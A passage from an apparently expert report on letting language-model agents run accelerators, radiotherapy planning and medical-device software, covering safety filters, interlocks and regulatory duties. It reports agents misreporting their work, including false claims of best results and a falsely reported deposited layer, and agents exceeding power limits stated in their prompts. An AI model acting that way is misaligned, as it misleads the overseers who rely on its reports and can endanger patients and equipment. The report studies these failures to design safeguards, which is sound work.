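Only the second script moved anything, and it needed an operator's approval. Approval apparently covered the script as a whole, so one decision allowed about 60 movements of each device. An operator who wanted to know what the machine would do had to read the code. The request was also fairly safe because the user's wording kept every device within gaps it had used in the previous three days.

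Hellert and colleagues report that the agent cut preparation time about a hundredfold, to a few minutes compared with several hours of writing and debugging a script by hand. The measurement itself still took about an hour. If preparation fell from five hours to three minutes, the whole job would fall from six hours to a little over one, less than a sixfold saving. They give no timings of people doing the same task, and they do not say how often the agent failed at it or at others. The demonstration shows that an agent can run an experiment on a working accelerator, but one success gives almost no information about its reliability.

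### Control code that must pass a simulation

The agent in *A hardware-safety-gated system for LLM-written native ARTIQ control code* (Wang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) had more freedom, because most of its scripts ran without a person's approval. It used Claude Opus 4.8 and worked on an apparatus at Duke University that holds a calcium ion and a charged molecule containing calcium in an electric field and controls them with lasers.

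The agent could write experiments from scratch, submit them, read the results and revise its code. A program called the safety filter sat between the agent and the apparatus, and forwarded a command only if it carried an authorisation tied to its exact contents. To authorise a script, the filter first checked it for forbidden kinds of instruction, then ran it on simulated hardware and compared each frequency, voltage and pulse with limits that the operators had set for each device.

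The filter blocked scripts that exceeded a limit. It also blocked scripts that used a device with no limits on file or whose simulation was inconclusive, and referred those to a person. The filter made these decisions without a language model.

Some actions always needed a person's approval, such as switching off the field that held the particles, which would have lost them. Using instruments outside the simulation, such as a separate waveform generator, also needed approval, though one approval could cover repeated use. The filter refused any script that operated the valve letting oxygen into the vacuum chamber. The oven that supplied calcium atoms had its own power supply, and the agent had no connection to it. This last safeguard is the simplest because it works even if the filter, its limits or the simulation is wrong.

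Wang and colleagues tested whether the filter would block ordinary work by giving it 631 realistic calibration scripts, and it approved them all. This measures false alarms, not how well the filter stops dangerous commands. They also ran the control system on a second apparatus, at the University of Maryland, but without any ions, so that test covered the software and electronics but not the physics.

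On the first apparatus, the agent built a calibration sequence with five stages. People supplied facts such as the alignment and power of the lasers, and the agent needed no further advice for four of the stages. In the other stage, which used a laser to cool the ions, an operator told the agent to take more measurements and find a faster method. The agent then shortened the cooling from about 80 milliseconds to 19.

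A harder task was to cancel magnetic noise from the mains supply. The agent succeeded, and the ion's signal then lasted about 1.5 milliseconds, up from 0.18. But it needed repeated help from the operator, who chose the measure of success, corrected the agent's description of the problem and pointed out misleading curve fits. The agent reported several times that it had reached the best possible result when it had only exhausted one approach.

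When Wang and colleagues later put the separate questions to the same model in fresh sessions, it answered them correctly. They conclude that the agent had the necessary knowledge but did not recognise when to change its approach. The test somewhat favours the model, because whoever wrote each question already knew what to ask. The evidence also comes from a single task, but if the conclusion holds, an agent could pass an exam on linac physics and still persist with the wrong explanation of a fault.

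The filter's simulated light detector always reads zero, so the simulation follows only one path through a script that reacts to measurements. The filter is therefore reliable only for scripts whose actions are fixed in advance. This limit matters for medical machines because a linac reacts to measurements throughout a treatment, and the count from its monitor chamber determines when the beam stops.

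Second, Wang and colleagues state that the filter cannot tell whether an experiment is sensible. A script can stay within every limit and still measure nothing useful. In their laboratory, the agent usually finds this out from its results and tries again.

### Recipes for an X-ray mirror

A sputtering machine knocks atoms off a block of material so that they settle on a surface in a thin layer. In *Agent-authored deposition recipes for X-ray multilayer mirrors*, Penkov, Fu and colleagues (2026) asked an agent to make a mirror from 30 pairs of ruthenium and carbon layers, each pair 6.85 nanometres thick. The agent wrote and ran recipes, which are programs in the machine's own language. It used Claude Opus 5 for the first attempts and Claude Fable 5.1 for the later ones.

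The machine's control application had 17 tools for agents. Twelve could only read information, four could check, upload, start or stop a recipe, and one could command a device directly. The agent's access key covered all of these except the direct command tool. The application checked every command against that key and applied the same interlocks to the agent as to people at the operator panels. These restrictions held regardless of the agent's instructions. Some other rules, such as the limit on how quickly electrical power could rise, existed only in written instructions that the operator had to apply.

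The first recipe passed every check, and the machine completed it twice without an alarm, but the layer pairs in both mirrors were about 20% too thick. The agent had calculated its timings from the laboratory's records, and the machine was depositing carbon 30% faster than those records indicated. The two mirrors differed by only 0.8%, so making more would not have revealed the error, but an independent X-ray measurement did. The agent used the measurement to correct the recipe, which reduced the error to 2.26%, within the researchers' 3% limit. A second correction reduced it to 0.79%.

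The interlocks could not detect two other mistakes. An operator forgot to load the glass, and the machine ran a full recipe on an empty holder because no sensor checked whether glass was present. The machine's configuration file also had the labels of the argon and nitrogen valves swapped. A person found that error before the agent used the real machine, but every earlier recipe tested on the emulator had matched the file and would have opened the wrong valve on the real machine.

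People also amended the agent's instructions seven times, partly to add knowledge missing from the records. One of them stopped a run after seeing that the machine had produced no plasma, the glowing gas that does the sputtering. The agent could not detect this because the power supply's reading was out of date. Another run left a valve nearly closed, and a person had to release it by hand.

People also recorded all the measurements used for scoring, and the agent could not change these records. This kept the agent's unsupported claims out of the results. In one case, the agent reported that part of a layer was in place after a run in which the machine had deposited nothing.

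In five runs the machine paused because a pressure controller had not responded. Each time, the agent read the log and retried, and the run continued. Retrying was correct in these runs, but Therac-25 operators also learned to press "P" to proceed at every pause. On a linac, the machine should control which faults allow a retry, and no operator, human or agent, should be able to override it.

The machine also took about 30 seconds to shut down fully, although the command to stop a recipe returned at once. On a linac that delivers 1,000 monitor units a minute, the same delay could add about 5 gray under reference conditions, more than twice a common session dose. An agent's stop command can therefore only supplement a circuit that cuts the beam immediately.

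The study covers one machine and four scored mirrors. The researchers had planned to compare the agent's recipe with a human-written one for the same control software, but they never made the mirror for that comparison. Penkov also owns the company that sells the control software, although the paper discloses this and lists the software's defects in detail.

### What the facilities advise

In *Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities* (September 2026), Du, Yin and colleagues draw on experience with agents at the Advanced Photon Source, a large synchrotron near Chicago. They advise treating an agent as an operator who may make mistakes and never relying on it to keep the machine safe. Written instructions are not enough because the model may misread them. LoopHIL's agents, for example, exceeded the power stated in their prompt.

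Du and colleagues recommend enforcing limits on movement, speed and exposure, and on dangerous combinations of settings, in firmware or the control system wherever possible, and otherwise in ordinary program code between the agent and the machine. A request outside these limits should fail before it reaches the hardware. They also recommend a gateway that makes every variable read-only unless a task needs to change it, and a lock that prevents two users or programs from moving the same instrument at once. A person should confirm actions with serious consequences and be able to take over immediately.

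In *Lightfall* (2026), a control system for synchrotron beamlines, a language-model agent must ask an operator for confirmation before high-stakes actions. This confirmation is meant only to reduce mistakes. Motor controllers and independent radiation-safety hardware block unsafe commands, whether they come from an agent or a person.

Dividing safeguards between programs can leave a gap. Du and colleagues describe a program that connects agents to beamline instruments and blocks changes to settings during a scan. It has no step for human approval, because its developers expect the agent's harness to provide one. If the harness lacks that step, the agent would move equipment without anyone reviewing the command. Whoever assembles such a system has to test it as a whole.

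The Advanced Photon Source gives agents less freedom on its main accelerator than the paper's general advice allows, because every beamline depends on that machine. Most of their work there is reading and analysis. One agent searched for the cause of an unwanted 60-hertz beam movement and found a magnet power supply that staff have now scheduled for inspection. Agents may change settings only on listed channels, within limits, and for predefined measurement procedures. To measure the quality of the injected beam, for example, an agent chooses the configuration and starts an existing routine rather than writing its own.

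Fermilab, the American particle physics laboratory, is more cautious about language models. *AI-Ready Control System for the Fermilab Accelerator Complex* (Miceli, Gottschalk and colleagues, 2026) proposes using them to search documents, answer questions and help write code that other people then review. The memo recommends that staff treat everything a model produces as a suggestion, and it describes models as supporting tools rather than autonomous agents.

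Fermilab's memo lists dozens of tasks to automate, including steering and focusing the beam, and some would use machine learning. But most of the laboratory's existing automation is at level 1 or below on a scale from 0 to 4. Those levels include scripts that tune the machine to a target chosen by a person. The control system covers more than 500,000 devices, settings and readings, and 30,000 of them can be reached only through equipment introduced over 50 years ago. An agent would have to work with whatever data that equipment provides.

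The two laboratories agree that people must review a model's work, but disagree on whether a model should send commands at all. Neither document can settle the question, because Miceli and colleagues report no trials of agents, and Du and colleagues describe successful uses without giving error rates.

*Proposal of an AI-Based Support Assistant for the ALICE-FIT Detector Setup* (2025) suggests introducing an assistant for a particle detector at CERN in stages. At first the assistant would only read data and give advice. Later it could propose commands from a short approved list, with limits on their values. The operator would see the exact low-level operations before confirming them, and a separate program would check that the detector was in a suitable state. This seems a better model for a linac than asking an operator to approve a script, because the operator can compare a short list of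 operations with what the machine is supposed to do.

### A patient in the beam

At the Advanced Light Source, a research accelerator, any interruption of the beam wastes at least half an hour, and possibly several hours, and affects dozens of experiments. A wrong magnet setting can also damage equipment. But staff can repair a magnet or repeat an experiment. Penkov and colleagues' agent produced two bad mirrors before it had the measurements to make a good one, and no clinic could let an agent learn that way on patients.

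Research accelerators also protect people by keeping them away from the beam. If someone opens the door of a radiation enclosure, independent hardware can shut the beam off. The same arrangement protects a clinic's staff, but the patient has to be in the room and in the beam's path. An agent's mistake at a synchrotron would normally irradiate someone only if the enclosure also failed, while a mistake on a clinical linac could be enough by itself to harm the patient.

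| Safeguard | Use on a linac |
|---|---|
| Independent hardware that stops the beam | Carries over, and matters more |
| Read-only access by default | Carries over to monitoring and fault-finding |
| Limits on single settings | Protect the machine, and the patient from extreme values |
| Blocks on dangerous combinations | Carry over |
| Simulation before a command runs | Can check the machine's movements, but not the patient's condition that day |
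| Approval by a person | Carries over if the person has time and independent information |
| Correction after a failed attempt | Possible on a test object, not on a patient |

At Tyler, the beam current and the turntable position were each normal for one type of treatment and lethal only together, so limits on single settings would not have prevented the overdoses. A filter like Wang and colleagues', which checks each device against its own limits, would need an additional rule about the combination. On a linac, that rule should also be enforced in hardware.

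A rule about combinations still cannot ensure that the dose is right. Under reference conditions, 200 monitor units deliver 2 gray and 600 deliver 6. Some treatments use a few very large doses, so a limit for the whole machine has to allow both. Even a low limit would miss some overdoses. On the day of the second Yakima accident, the prescribed dose was 0.86 gray, so an ordinary session of 2 gray would have delivered more than twice that amount.

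A tighter safeguard would take the limits for each session from the patient's approved plan. If the plan called for 200 units and the agent sent 600, the control system would reject the command. This would catch many slips by human or agent operators. It would not catch a plan that belonged to another patient, relied on an outdated scan or contained a dose approved by mistake. In those cases, the linac would deliver the wrong treatment despite following the plan correctly, like the sputtering machine with its faulty carbon rate.

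The plan is also a weaker check if an agent drafted it. An agent that misread the prescription as 6 gray would write 600 units into the plan, and the control system would accept the command for 600 units. The limit would repeat the agent's mistake, much as a coding agent's tests can repeat a fault in its code. Protection would then depend on the people and independent calculations that checked the plan before treatment.

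## Language-model agents in radiotherapy planning

Language-model agents can draft treatment plans inside the commercial software that clinics use. In most published trials, they replanned treatment for patients who had already finished it, so that researchers could compare the agent's plan with the one the clinic had delivered. The agents changed settings in the planning system and sent nothing to a linac.

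### The optimisation loop

A planner usually describes the dose the patient should receive, and an optimiser in the planning system searches for machine settings, including the shape and strength of each beam, that come close to it. The system divides the scan into small blocks called voxels and calculates the dose in each. The planner expresses the desired dose as objectives, such as at least 70 gray (Gy) in the target or at most 45 Gy in the spinal cord, and each objective has a priority.

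Nusrat and Thind (2026), in *OpenGray*, a set of planning tests, give typical penalties for voxels that miss an objective:

Target: (*p*/*N*) × Σ max(*l* − *dᵢ*, 0)²

Organ: (*p*/*N*) × Σ max(*dᵢ* − *l*, 0)²

Here *dᵢ* is the dose in voxel *i*, *N* is the number of voxels, and *l* and *p* are the objective's dose level and priority. The optimiser minimises the sum of all the penalties, so it balances underdosing the target against overdosing an organ and does not guarantee that either objective will be met.

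An agent works around the optimiser in a loop:

1. The planning system optimises the plan and calculates the dose.
2. The harness gives the agent the dose statistics and the clinical goals.
3. The agent identifies the failing goals and proposes new dose levels or priorities.
4. The harness enters the changes, and the planning system optimises again.
5. The loop ends when every goal passes or the attempts run out.

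The next example uses invented numbers, apart from the two goals, which come from Miao, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *RadOncGym*. The target must receive at least 66.5 Gy and the cord at most 45 Gy. Suppose the whole target receives *t* gray and the cord beside it always receives two-thirds of that. With a target objective of 70 Gy at priority 1, the optimiser minimises

(70 − *t*)² + *p*(2*t*/3 − *l*)²

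and the minimum lies at *t* = (70 + 2*pl*/3) / (1 + 4*p*/9).

| Illustrative settings | Target dose | Cord dose | Goals met |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start: cord objective 45 Gy, priority 1 | 69.2 Gy | 46.2 Gy | Target only |
| Option A: priority raised to 3 | 68.6 Gy | 45.7 Gy | Target only |
| Option B: cord objective lowered to 40 Gy | 66.9 Gy | 44.6 Gy | Both |

The agent reads a cord dose of 46.2 Gy and has to adjust the plan to reduce it. Lowering the objective to 40 Gy works. Raising the priority would not bring the cord below 45 Gy, however high it was set, because the penalty disappears at that level. Experienced planners know to lower the objective, but a language model may raise the priority instead.

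Nusrat and Thind also published the log of a real case. SAGE, an agent at Henry Ford Health in Detroit, was planning radiosurgery, which gives a small target one very large dose, in this case a prescribed 21 Gy.

| Attempt | Share of target receiving 21 Gy (goal: over 95%) | Highest dose in target (goal: under 26.5 Gy) | Normal brain receiving 12 Gy (goal: under 10 cm³) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21.8% | 22.2 Gy | 3.25 cm³ |
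| 2 | 60.7% | 23.0 Gy | 3.43 cm³ |
| 3 | 88.0% | 23.6 Gy | 3.32 cm³ |
| 4 | 96.6% | 25.7 Gy | 3.79 cm³ |

SAGE changes only the priorities. Over the four attempts, it lowered the priority of the limit on the target's highest dose from 100 to 35 and relaxed three objectives that restrained the dose around the target. Coverage rose, and the highest dose stayed just within its limit.

### Head-and-neck plans without examples

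Yang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Zero-Shot Large Language Model Agents for Fully Automated Radiotherapy Treatment Planning*, connected GPT-4.1 to Eclipse, a widely used planning system. "Zero-shot" means that the agent was given no earlier plans. It replanned the treatment of 20 patients whom Duke University's clinic had treated for head-and-neck cancer. These cases are difficult because the tumour often lies against the salivary glands, the throat or the spinal cord. Every patient was prescribed 70 Gy to the main target, in sessions of 2 Gy. The agent worked from the same outlines and prescriptions as the dosimetrists who had made the clinical plans.

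The researchers ran the agent with and without planning hints about the range of values to expect in Eclipse and how each setting affects the dose. The table gives average doses in gray.

| | Clinical plans | Agent with hints | Agent without hints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest dose anywhere | 76.2 | 74.5 | 74.2 |
| Brainstem, highest | 22.1 | 24.6 | 27.6 |
| Spinal cord with 5 mm margin, highest | 44.9 | 44.5 | 48.9 |
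| Left parotid (a salivary gland), median | 22.7 | 19.2 | 23.2 |
| Larynx, median | 33.2 | 29.4 | 36.2 |
| Pharynx, median | 47.5 | 39.9 | 49.2 |

With hints, the agent matched or improved on the clinical plans for most organs, although the brainstem received a slightly higher dose. Without hints, the average spinal cord dose rose well above 45 Gy, the limit in the paper's example case. The agent worked without example plans but relied on an expert's knowledge of the software, much as the firmware agents needed expert knowledge of Zephyr.

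In the example case, the agent tried to bring the jawbone's highest dose below 70 Gy by lowering the objective to 58 Gy. The dose stayed near 70 Gy while the penalty grew, so the agent sensibly relaxed the objective to protect the target's coverage. The case took less than five minutes.

Although the cord dose in the agent's 20 plans averaged 44.46 Gy, at least one plan must have exceeded 45 Gy, because the standard deviation of 3.47 Gy would otherwise be impossible. At least one clinical plan must also have exceeded 45 Gy. The agent's lower parotid dose may reflect a different aim rather than better planning. When a parotid overlapped the target, physicians sometimes gave no numerical limit, and the dosimetrists concentrated on other organs, while the agent still tried to spare the parotid.

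All 20 patients had already received their clinical plans, so no agent plan in this study treated anyone.

### Seven agents in one planning system

Maniscalco, Park and colleagues (2026) ran the most thorough test in a commercial planning system, described in *Autonomous radiotherapy planning via agentic orchestration using a multimodal TPS-integrated compound AI*. Their program divides the work among seven agents, all using GPT-5.2. One reads the dose statistics, another looks at images of the dose on the scan, a third proposes changes and a fourth can reject them. Only one agent can send commands to the planning system. A separate neural network predicts an achievable dose for each patient, which gives the agents their first set of objectives.

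The agents replanned 60 past cases at UT Southwestern Medical Center in Dallas, 20 each of brain, lung and prostate cancer. Half used intensity-modulated treatment from fixed angles (IMRT), and half used arcs in which the machine rotates around the patient (VMAT). Each plan's score was the share of written dose criteria it met.

| Cases | Clinical plans | Agents' plans | Better / equal / worse |
|---|---|---|---|
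| All 60 | 85.2% | 89.8% | 35 / 13 / 12 |
| IMRT (30) | 84.3% | 94.1% | 25 / 5 / 0 |
| VMAT (30) | 86.1% | 85.6% | 10 / 8 / 12 |

The advantage was limited to IMRT. Maniscalco and colleagues suggest that the planning system let the agents change objectives only before each VMAT optimisation started, while a person can adjust them during the optimisation.

The 89.8% is also an average of each patient's best result from five rounds. The average after the fifth round was 86.0%, and more than half of the cases had peaked by the second. The agents often kept changing a plan after it had stopped improving. A clinic could have a program keep the best version, so the higher figure is still meaningful.

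The agents also relied on some human planning, because they used the beam arrangement from each clinical plan. Maniscalco and colleagues acknowledge that a physician may have accepted a missed criterion for an unrecorded reason, in which case a plan with a higher score could be worse for the patient. They report an average of 101 minutes per case, compared with 66.5 hours at their clinic, but the clinic's figure is elapsed time and includes nights and waiting. These patients, too, had already been treated.

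### Whether the language model is what helps

Ordinary search programs can also adjust priorities. Miao and colleagues compared them with a language-model agent on 60 public head-and-neck cases, outside any clinical planning system. With three full optimisations per case, GPT-5.6 Sol reduced the average violation of the dose goals by 0.61 Gy, compared with 0.23 Gy for the best search program. With 16 optimisations, the best search program achieved a reduction of 0.65 Gy. On this evidence, the agent's advantage lies more in saving computing time than in finding plans that a search would miss.

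Nusrat and Thind compared an agent using GPT-5.6 Terra with a rule-based planning script. On 25 difficult requests that they knew were achievable, the agent met every essential dose goal in 38 of 50 attempts and the script in 19 of 25, or 76% for both. The script has an advantage in a clinic because it does the same thing every time.

### Requests that no plan can meet

When a plan misses a goal, the planner may have done poorly or the request may have been impossible. To distinguish the two, Nusrat and Thind built requests that they could prove impossible. In one, the target and the jawbone shared 631 voxels. The target's goal allowed at most 286 voxels below 53.2 Gy, and the jawbone's goal allowed at most three above 47.7 Gy. Every shared voxel had to break at least one of these dose limits, but the two goals together allowed only 289 exceptions, so any plan would have at least 342 too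 many.

The agent should have stopped and asked for review, but it did so in only 5 of 20 attempts at requests of this kind. A simple arithmetic check, written in advance for this conflict, caught nine of the ten requests from the same case summary. The agent did far better when the conflict was obvious from the request itself. It referred for review all 60 requests that named a missing organ, and 56 of 58 in which the target's required dose exceeded the limit for the whole body.

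In its 15 misses, the agent submitted a plan and listed the goals it had not met. Nusrat and Thind count these as failures. That is slightly harsh, since a physician who read the list would know that the plan fell short, though not that the request was impossible. The agent also had instructions to declare a request impossible only after demonstrating a conflict. Its overall score was still 92.1%, because this type of request made up only 9% of the total.

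A similar weakness appears in the logs of SAGE, a clinical planning system. Nusrat and Thind examined 39 runs for 31 patients, planned between July and September 2026. In 35 runs the plan met every goal, usually after one dose calculation. In the other four, which involved two patients, one goal failed at all ten attempts allowed. For one patient, too much normal brain received 12 Gy in the first run. In the second run the plan met the brain goal, but at most 82% of the target received the prescribed dose, and the goal was 95%.

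SAGE correctly identified the failing goals in all 88 of its replies, but it had no command for stopping or asking for help. In one run, it was instructed to flag a goal as unachievable if it still failed after four attempts. But the harness showed the model only its last three attempts, not how many it had made, so at the seventh attempt it counted three and continued.

Another run failed in a way that would not have been visible in the final dose figures. The model shortened a list of seven objectives with an ellipsis, and only the first, a limit for the point where the optic nerves cross, reached the planning system, Eclipse. Eclipse calculated no new dose in the last two attempts, and the log repeated the old values.

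### From planning to the whole course of treatment

*RadOnc-Agent* (Jiang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a broader system from the Mayo Clinic. A language model receives requests in ordinary language and passes them to 26 functions, which include outlining organs, producing plans, assessing whether a patient needs a new plan during treatment and following up afterwards. Specialised programs do the calculations, and the model chooses which to call and passes results between them.

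The model chose the right function in 98.8% of 7,800 single requests. In offline tests on 60 past patients' records, it completed 348 of 360 workflows. A workflow counted as completed if every required function ran and returned a readable result, regardless of the quality of the outlines or plans. One function flagged 22 of the 24 patients whose clinic later changed their plan, and wrongly flagged three of the other 36.

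The most useful safety result involves mismatched identities, such as a request that combines two patients' records. Ordinary program code checked each request before it reached a function, and none of the 360 mismatches got through. When the researchers switched off this code in a simulated test, 343 got through. The model had detected only 19 by itself. Du and colleagues recommend the same division of work for research accelerators.

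### How much authority the agents have

Most other planning studies also use past patients. Nusrat, Luo and colleagues (2026) tested SAGE on 17 prostate cases in *Local large language model‐guided optimization for prostate radiotherapy planning*. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) used 70 previously treated cervical cancer patients in *A virtual physicist framework integrating dose prediction and large language models*. SAGE's radiosurgery runs from July to September 2026 come closest to current clinical work. The audit covers only the planning, so it does not show that a linac delivered any of those plans.

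In these studies, which run to November 2026, the agents act only within the planning system. A clinic or manufacturer could have let an agent control a linac without publishing the test. Online adaptive treatment may be where agents first move closer to controlling the machine. Staff revise the plan while the patient lies on the treatment couch, which leaves them minutes to check it, and Jiang and colleagues cite an agent that already coordinates functions in this kind of planning.

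In their review *Applications of Large Language Models in Radiation Oncology*, Ding, Holmes and colleagues (2026) advise clinics to treat a model's output as a draft unless they have thoroughly validated and constrained the system. How well this protects patients depends on the checks applied to the draft.

### The checks between a plan and a patient

Clinics differ in which checks they apply to which plans, but the usual ones catch different errors.

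| Check | Errors it can catch | Errors it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Physician approval: the oncologist examines the dose on the scan | Wrong target, poor coverage, too much dose to an organ | A calculation fault that leaves the displayed dose looking normal |
| Physicist review: a second specialist compares the plan with the prescription and the records | Wrong scan, wrong number of sessions, unusual machine settings | A plausible mistake in an outline |
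| Independent dose calculation: a separate program or a hand calculation repeats the sum | A fault in the planning system's calculation, some data-entry errors | A wrong prescription, scan or outline, which it takes as given |
| Measurement: staff deliver the plan to a test object containing detectors | A plan the machine cannot deliver accurately, a damaged file, a wrong beam time | A wrong prescription, scan or outline |
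| Machine interlocks: the linac compares its own state with the plan | A departure from the plan during delivery | Any error in the plan itself |

A physician could easily reject SAGE's plan with 82% coverage, because the shortfall is visible. An agent that both outlined the target and planned the dose could make a more dangerous mistake by leaving out part of the tumour. The dose statistics would still look excellent, the independent calculation would match the plan, and the measurement would show that the linac could deliver it. Only a person who looked at the scan would be likely to notice the omission.

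### The Panama overexposures

At the National Oncology Institute in Panama City, software and the people using it caused 28 overexposures without any fault in the treatment machine. The clinic's cobalt-60 unit exposed a radioactive source for a time calculated by a planning system. Staff placed metal blocks in the beam to shield healthy tissue. The planning system accepted at most four blocks, but the oncologists wanted a fifth for some patients with pelvic cancers.

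From August 2000, staff got around the limit by entering several blocks as one shape with a hole in it. The software accepted the shape but, depending on how staff traced the outline, could calculate about twice the correct treatment time without warning. A session meant to deliver 2 Gy would then deliver about 4 Gy.

Physicians noticed unusually severe reactions late in 2000, but the clinic did not find the cause until March 2001. An International Atomic Energy Agency team investigated that May and found the cobalt unit correctly calibrated and working properly. Eight of the 28 patients had died by then, and the team concluded that radiation had probably caused at least five of the deaths.

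No interlock could have helped, because the machine followed its instructions. The plan looked normal, so the physicians could not see the error. A hand calculation of the treatment time or a measurement in a water tank would have exposed a twofold error, but the staff used the new method on patients without first testing it in either way.

An agent that met the same limit could find the same workaround. It would not detect the error in its loop, because the dose statistics it reads come from the software that made the error.

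## What medical device rules ask of agent-written software

A manufacturer may use a coding agent to write software for a medical device. An agent may also be part of the device, but the manufacturer must then show that the agent itself is safe in use. Both points follow from what the main rules require of a manufacturer and from the lack of any rule about who or what writes the code, though neither is stated explicitly.

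IEC 62304 is the central standard for developing and maintaining medical device software. Its American edition, AAMI's *Medical device software* (2016), lets manufacturers decide who performs each task, provided the task is completed and documented. Auditors judge compliance by inspecting the documents and assessing the work. The manufacturer is the "natural or legal person" responsible for the device, even if a third party designs it. An AI agent is neither a natural nor a legal person, so the manufacturer remains responsible.

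| Rule | Subject | Status in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| IEC 62304 | Development and maintenance of device software | 2006 edition with a 2015 amendment |
| ISO 14971 | Risk management for the whole device | 2019 edition |
| IEC 60601-2-1 | Safety of medical electron accelerators | 2020 edition |
| ISO 13485 | Quality management, including software tools | 2016 edition; part of US device rules since 2 February 2026 |
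| FDA software assurance guidance | Software used in production and quality management | Final; current version issued on 3 February 2026; not binding |
| EU Medical Device Regulation | Sale of devices in the EU | Applies since May 2021 |
| EU AI Act | AI systems, including those in devices | Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products start on 2 August 2028, after a 2026 amendment |

### Safety classes and risk

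IEC 62304 grades software by the harm it could cause. IEC's *Medical device software* (2015), an amendment to the standard, defines the current grades. The manufacturer considers the worst situation the software could contribute to, then accounts for any protection outside the software. Software is Class A if no unacceptable risk remains, Class B if an unacceptable risk remains but could not cause serious injury, and Class C if that risk could cause serious injury or death.

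The outside protection may be hardware, separate software or a clinical procedure. The same editing code could therefore have been Class C on the Therac-25 and a lower class on the Therac-20, whose independent circuits kept the beam off. A manufacturer may add such protection later and reclassify the software.

A good test record does not lower the software's safety class. The Johner Institute, a German consultancy for device makers, points out that when manufacturers choose a class, they must assume the software will fail. Class C software would therefore stay in Class C even if the agent that wrote it produced correct firmware 99% of the time.

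Every class requires system tests, a recorded link between each requirement and its test, and retesting after changes. Class C also requires a detailed design for each software unit and its interfaces. If safety depends on keeping two parts of the software separate, the manufacturer must show that the separation works, for example by running them on different processors.

These grades are likely to remain for several years. NSF's *IEC 62304, Draft of the 2nd Edition* (2025) describes a proposal to replace them with two levels, with Classes B and C combined into the stricter one. The committee received almost 1,500 comments on its first draft. In July 2026 the Johner Institute expected a second draft within weeks and publication perhaps in 2029.

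The classes depend on the risk analysis that ISO 14971 requires. For each hazard, the manufacturer estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be, reduces the risk where necessary and checks that the protection works. To reduce a risk, the manufacturer considers a safer design first, then protective measures, and then warnings.

For linacs, IEC 60601-2-1 also requires two dose monitoring systems, so that one can stop the beam if the other fails, and a timer as a further backup. If the same agent writes the code for both monitors, it could make the same mistake in each.

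### A coding agent as a development tool

ISO 13485 requires manufacturers to validate the software they use in quality management, production and measurement, with effort proportionate to the risk. FDA's *Computer Software Assurance for Production and Quality Management System Software* (2026) recommends how to do this and names artificial intelligence tools among the software it covers.

The guidance does not cover verification of the device's own software. Its examples of development tools include those used to write firmware for factory equipment, but not an agent that writes firmware for the device. But design is part of a manufacturer's quality system, so a cautious company would validate such an agent. The company would still have to verify everything the agent wrote, because validating a tool doesn't prove that a particular output is correct.

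Under the guidance, the manufacturer defines what the tool is for, then identifies reasonably foreseeable failures, even unlikely ones. Unsupported claims of success are foreseeable because LoopHIL's small models produced them repeatedly. A tool has a high process risk if its failure could foreseeably lead to a quality problem that compromises safety.

FDA illustrates this with software that restocks factory materials. The risk is high if the software also checks the deliveries, but not if a qualified person checks each one before use. The table applies the same reasoning to agents, and its ratings are inferences from FDA's examples.

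| The agent's task | Likely process risk |
|---|---|
| Route change requests to the right department | Not high |
| Write test scripts for factory software in a separate test environment | Not high |
| Propose whether a finished linac passes its factory test, with a person checking the measurements | Probably not high |
| Decide alone whether a finished linac passes | High |

The human check greatly lowers the rating. The lower rating is justified only if the person would notice a mistake, and a reviewer who approves whatever the agent proposes adds little protection.

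FDA also expects production and quality software to remain validated throughout its use. This is difficult with an agent because the supplier may replace the model, and even a small change to the harness or a skill can alter the results. A manufacturer could hold the model, harness and skills at fixed versions, and test the agent on a set of past code changes with known faults before adopting a new version of any of them. It would also need to record which model wrote each code change to show that it had validated that model.

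### One change to a dose-monitor timeout

A hypothetical example shows how these duties work together. A linac's Class C software stops the beam if the newest reading from the monitor chamber is more than 100 milliseconds old. Clinics report unnecessary stops, which occur because other messages sometimes delay a reading until it is 120 milliseconds old. An engineer asks a coding agent to raise the limit to 250 milliseconds, which means changing one number.

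The extra delay seems harmless in normal use. At 1,000 monitor units a minute, the linac delivers about 1.7 units in 100 milliseconds and 4.2 units in 250. The extra 2.5 units add only 0.025 gray under reference conditions.

But a timeout matters most when there is another fault. If the wrong beam current raised the dose rate a hundredfold, the patient would receive about 1.7 gray in 100 milliseconds and 4.2 gray in 250. The extra 150 milliseconds could add more than a common session dose before the software stopped the beam. The risk analysis has to establish whether an independent circuit would stop it sooner.

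| Record | What the agent could draft | What needs an independent check |
|---|---|---|
| Problem report and change request | A summary of the clinics' logs and the proposed change | Whether to lengthen the limit or repair the delay |
| Risk analysis | Hazardous situations and the dose in each | The worst case, and whether the other dose monitor and the timer still protect the patient |
| Software requirement | "Stop the beam within 250 milliseconds of the last valid reading" | Whether that time is safe and includes switching off the beam |
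| Detailed design | How often the software checks the reading's age | Timing, shared variables and other code that uses the same limit |
| Source code | The new value | Review by an engineer who understands the surrounding code |
| Unit and integration tests | Tests just below and above the limit | Tests by someone who works from the requirement and has not seen the code |
| System test record | Software version, equipment, date and results | Time from the last reading to beam-off, measured on the real hardware |
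| Release record | Completed tasks and known remaining faults | Whether the evidence justifies release |

Changing the right number may not be enough to meet the requirement. Suppose the software checks the reading's age every 50 milliseconds. A reading could be almost 300 milliseconds old before the software reacts, and the beam would then need a little more time to stop. The program would break the requirement even though its source code contained the number 250, and a unit test with readings aged 249 and 251 milliseconds would still pass.

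A HIL test could find the delay if its instrument measured the beam-off signal and the test varied when readings stopped. A test that always stopped the readings just before the next check could miss the delay, just as a script with fixed timing could miss the Therac-25's rollover.

IEC 62304 requires the manufacturer to evaluate whether its tests are adequate, but it leaves the division of work to the manufacturer, so one agent may write both the code and the tests. The manufacturer should therefore separate the two tasks itself, at least for Class C software. In the experiments by Konstantinou and colleagues, tests that a model wrote without seeing the faulty code found more of its faults than tests written with the code in view.

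The system test record must also name the person responsible for running the test and recording the result, even when an agent runs the bench overnight. If the agent can alter the log, that person needs a copy from a source the agent cannot access.

The manufacturer is responsible for the release. In the EU, it must also have a qualified employee or adviser who ensures that devices are properly checked before release. A contract may require the agent's supplier to compensate the manufacturer, but it does not transfer the manufacturer's duties under device law.

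Finally, the manufacturer has to decide whether a regulator must see the change. Linacs usually enter the US market through premarket notification, and a change that could significantly affect safety needs a new one. A longer limit on a dose monitor would at least require a documented assessment. In the EU, the manufacturer may have to consult the notified body, the independent organisation that assesses the device.

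### Changes approved in advance

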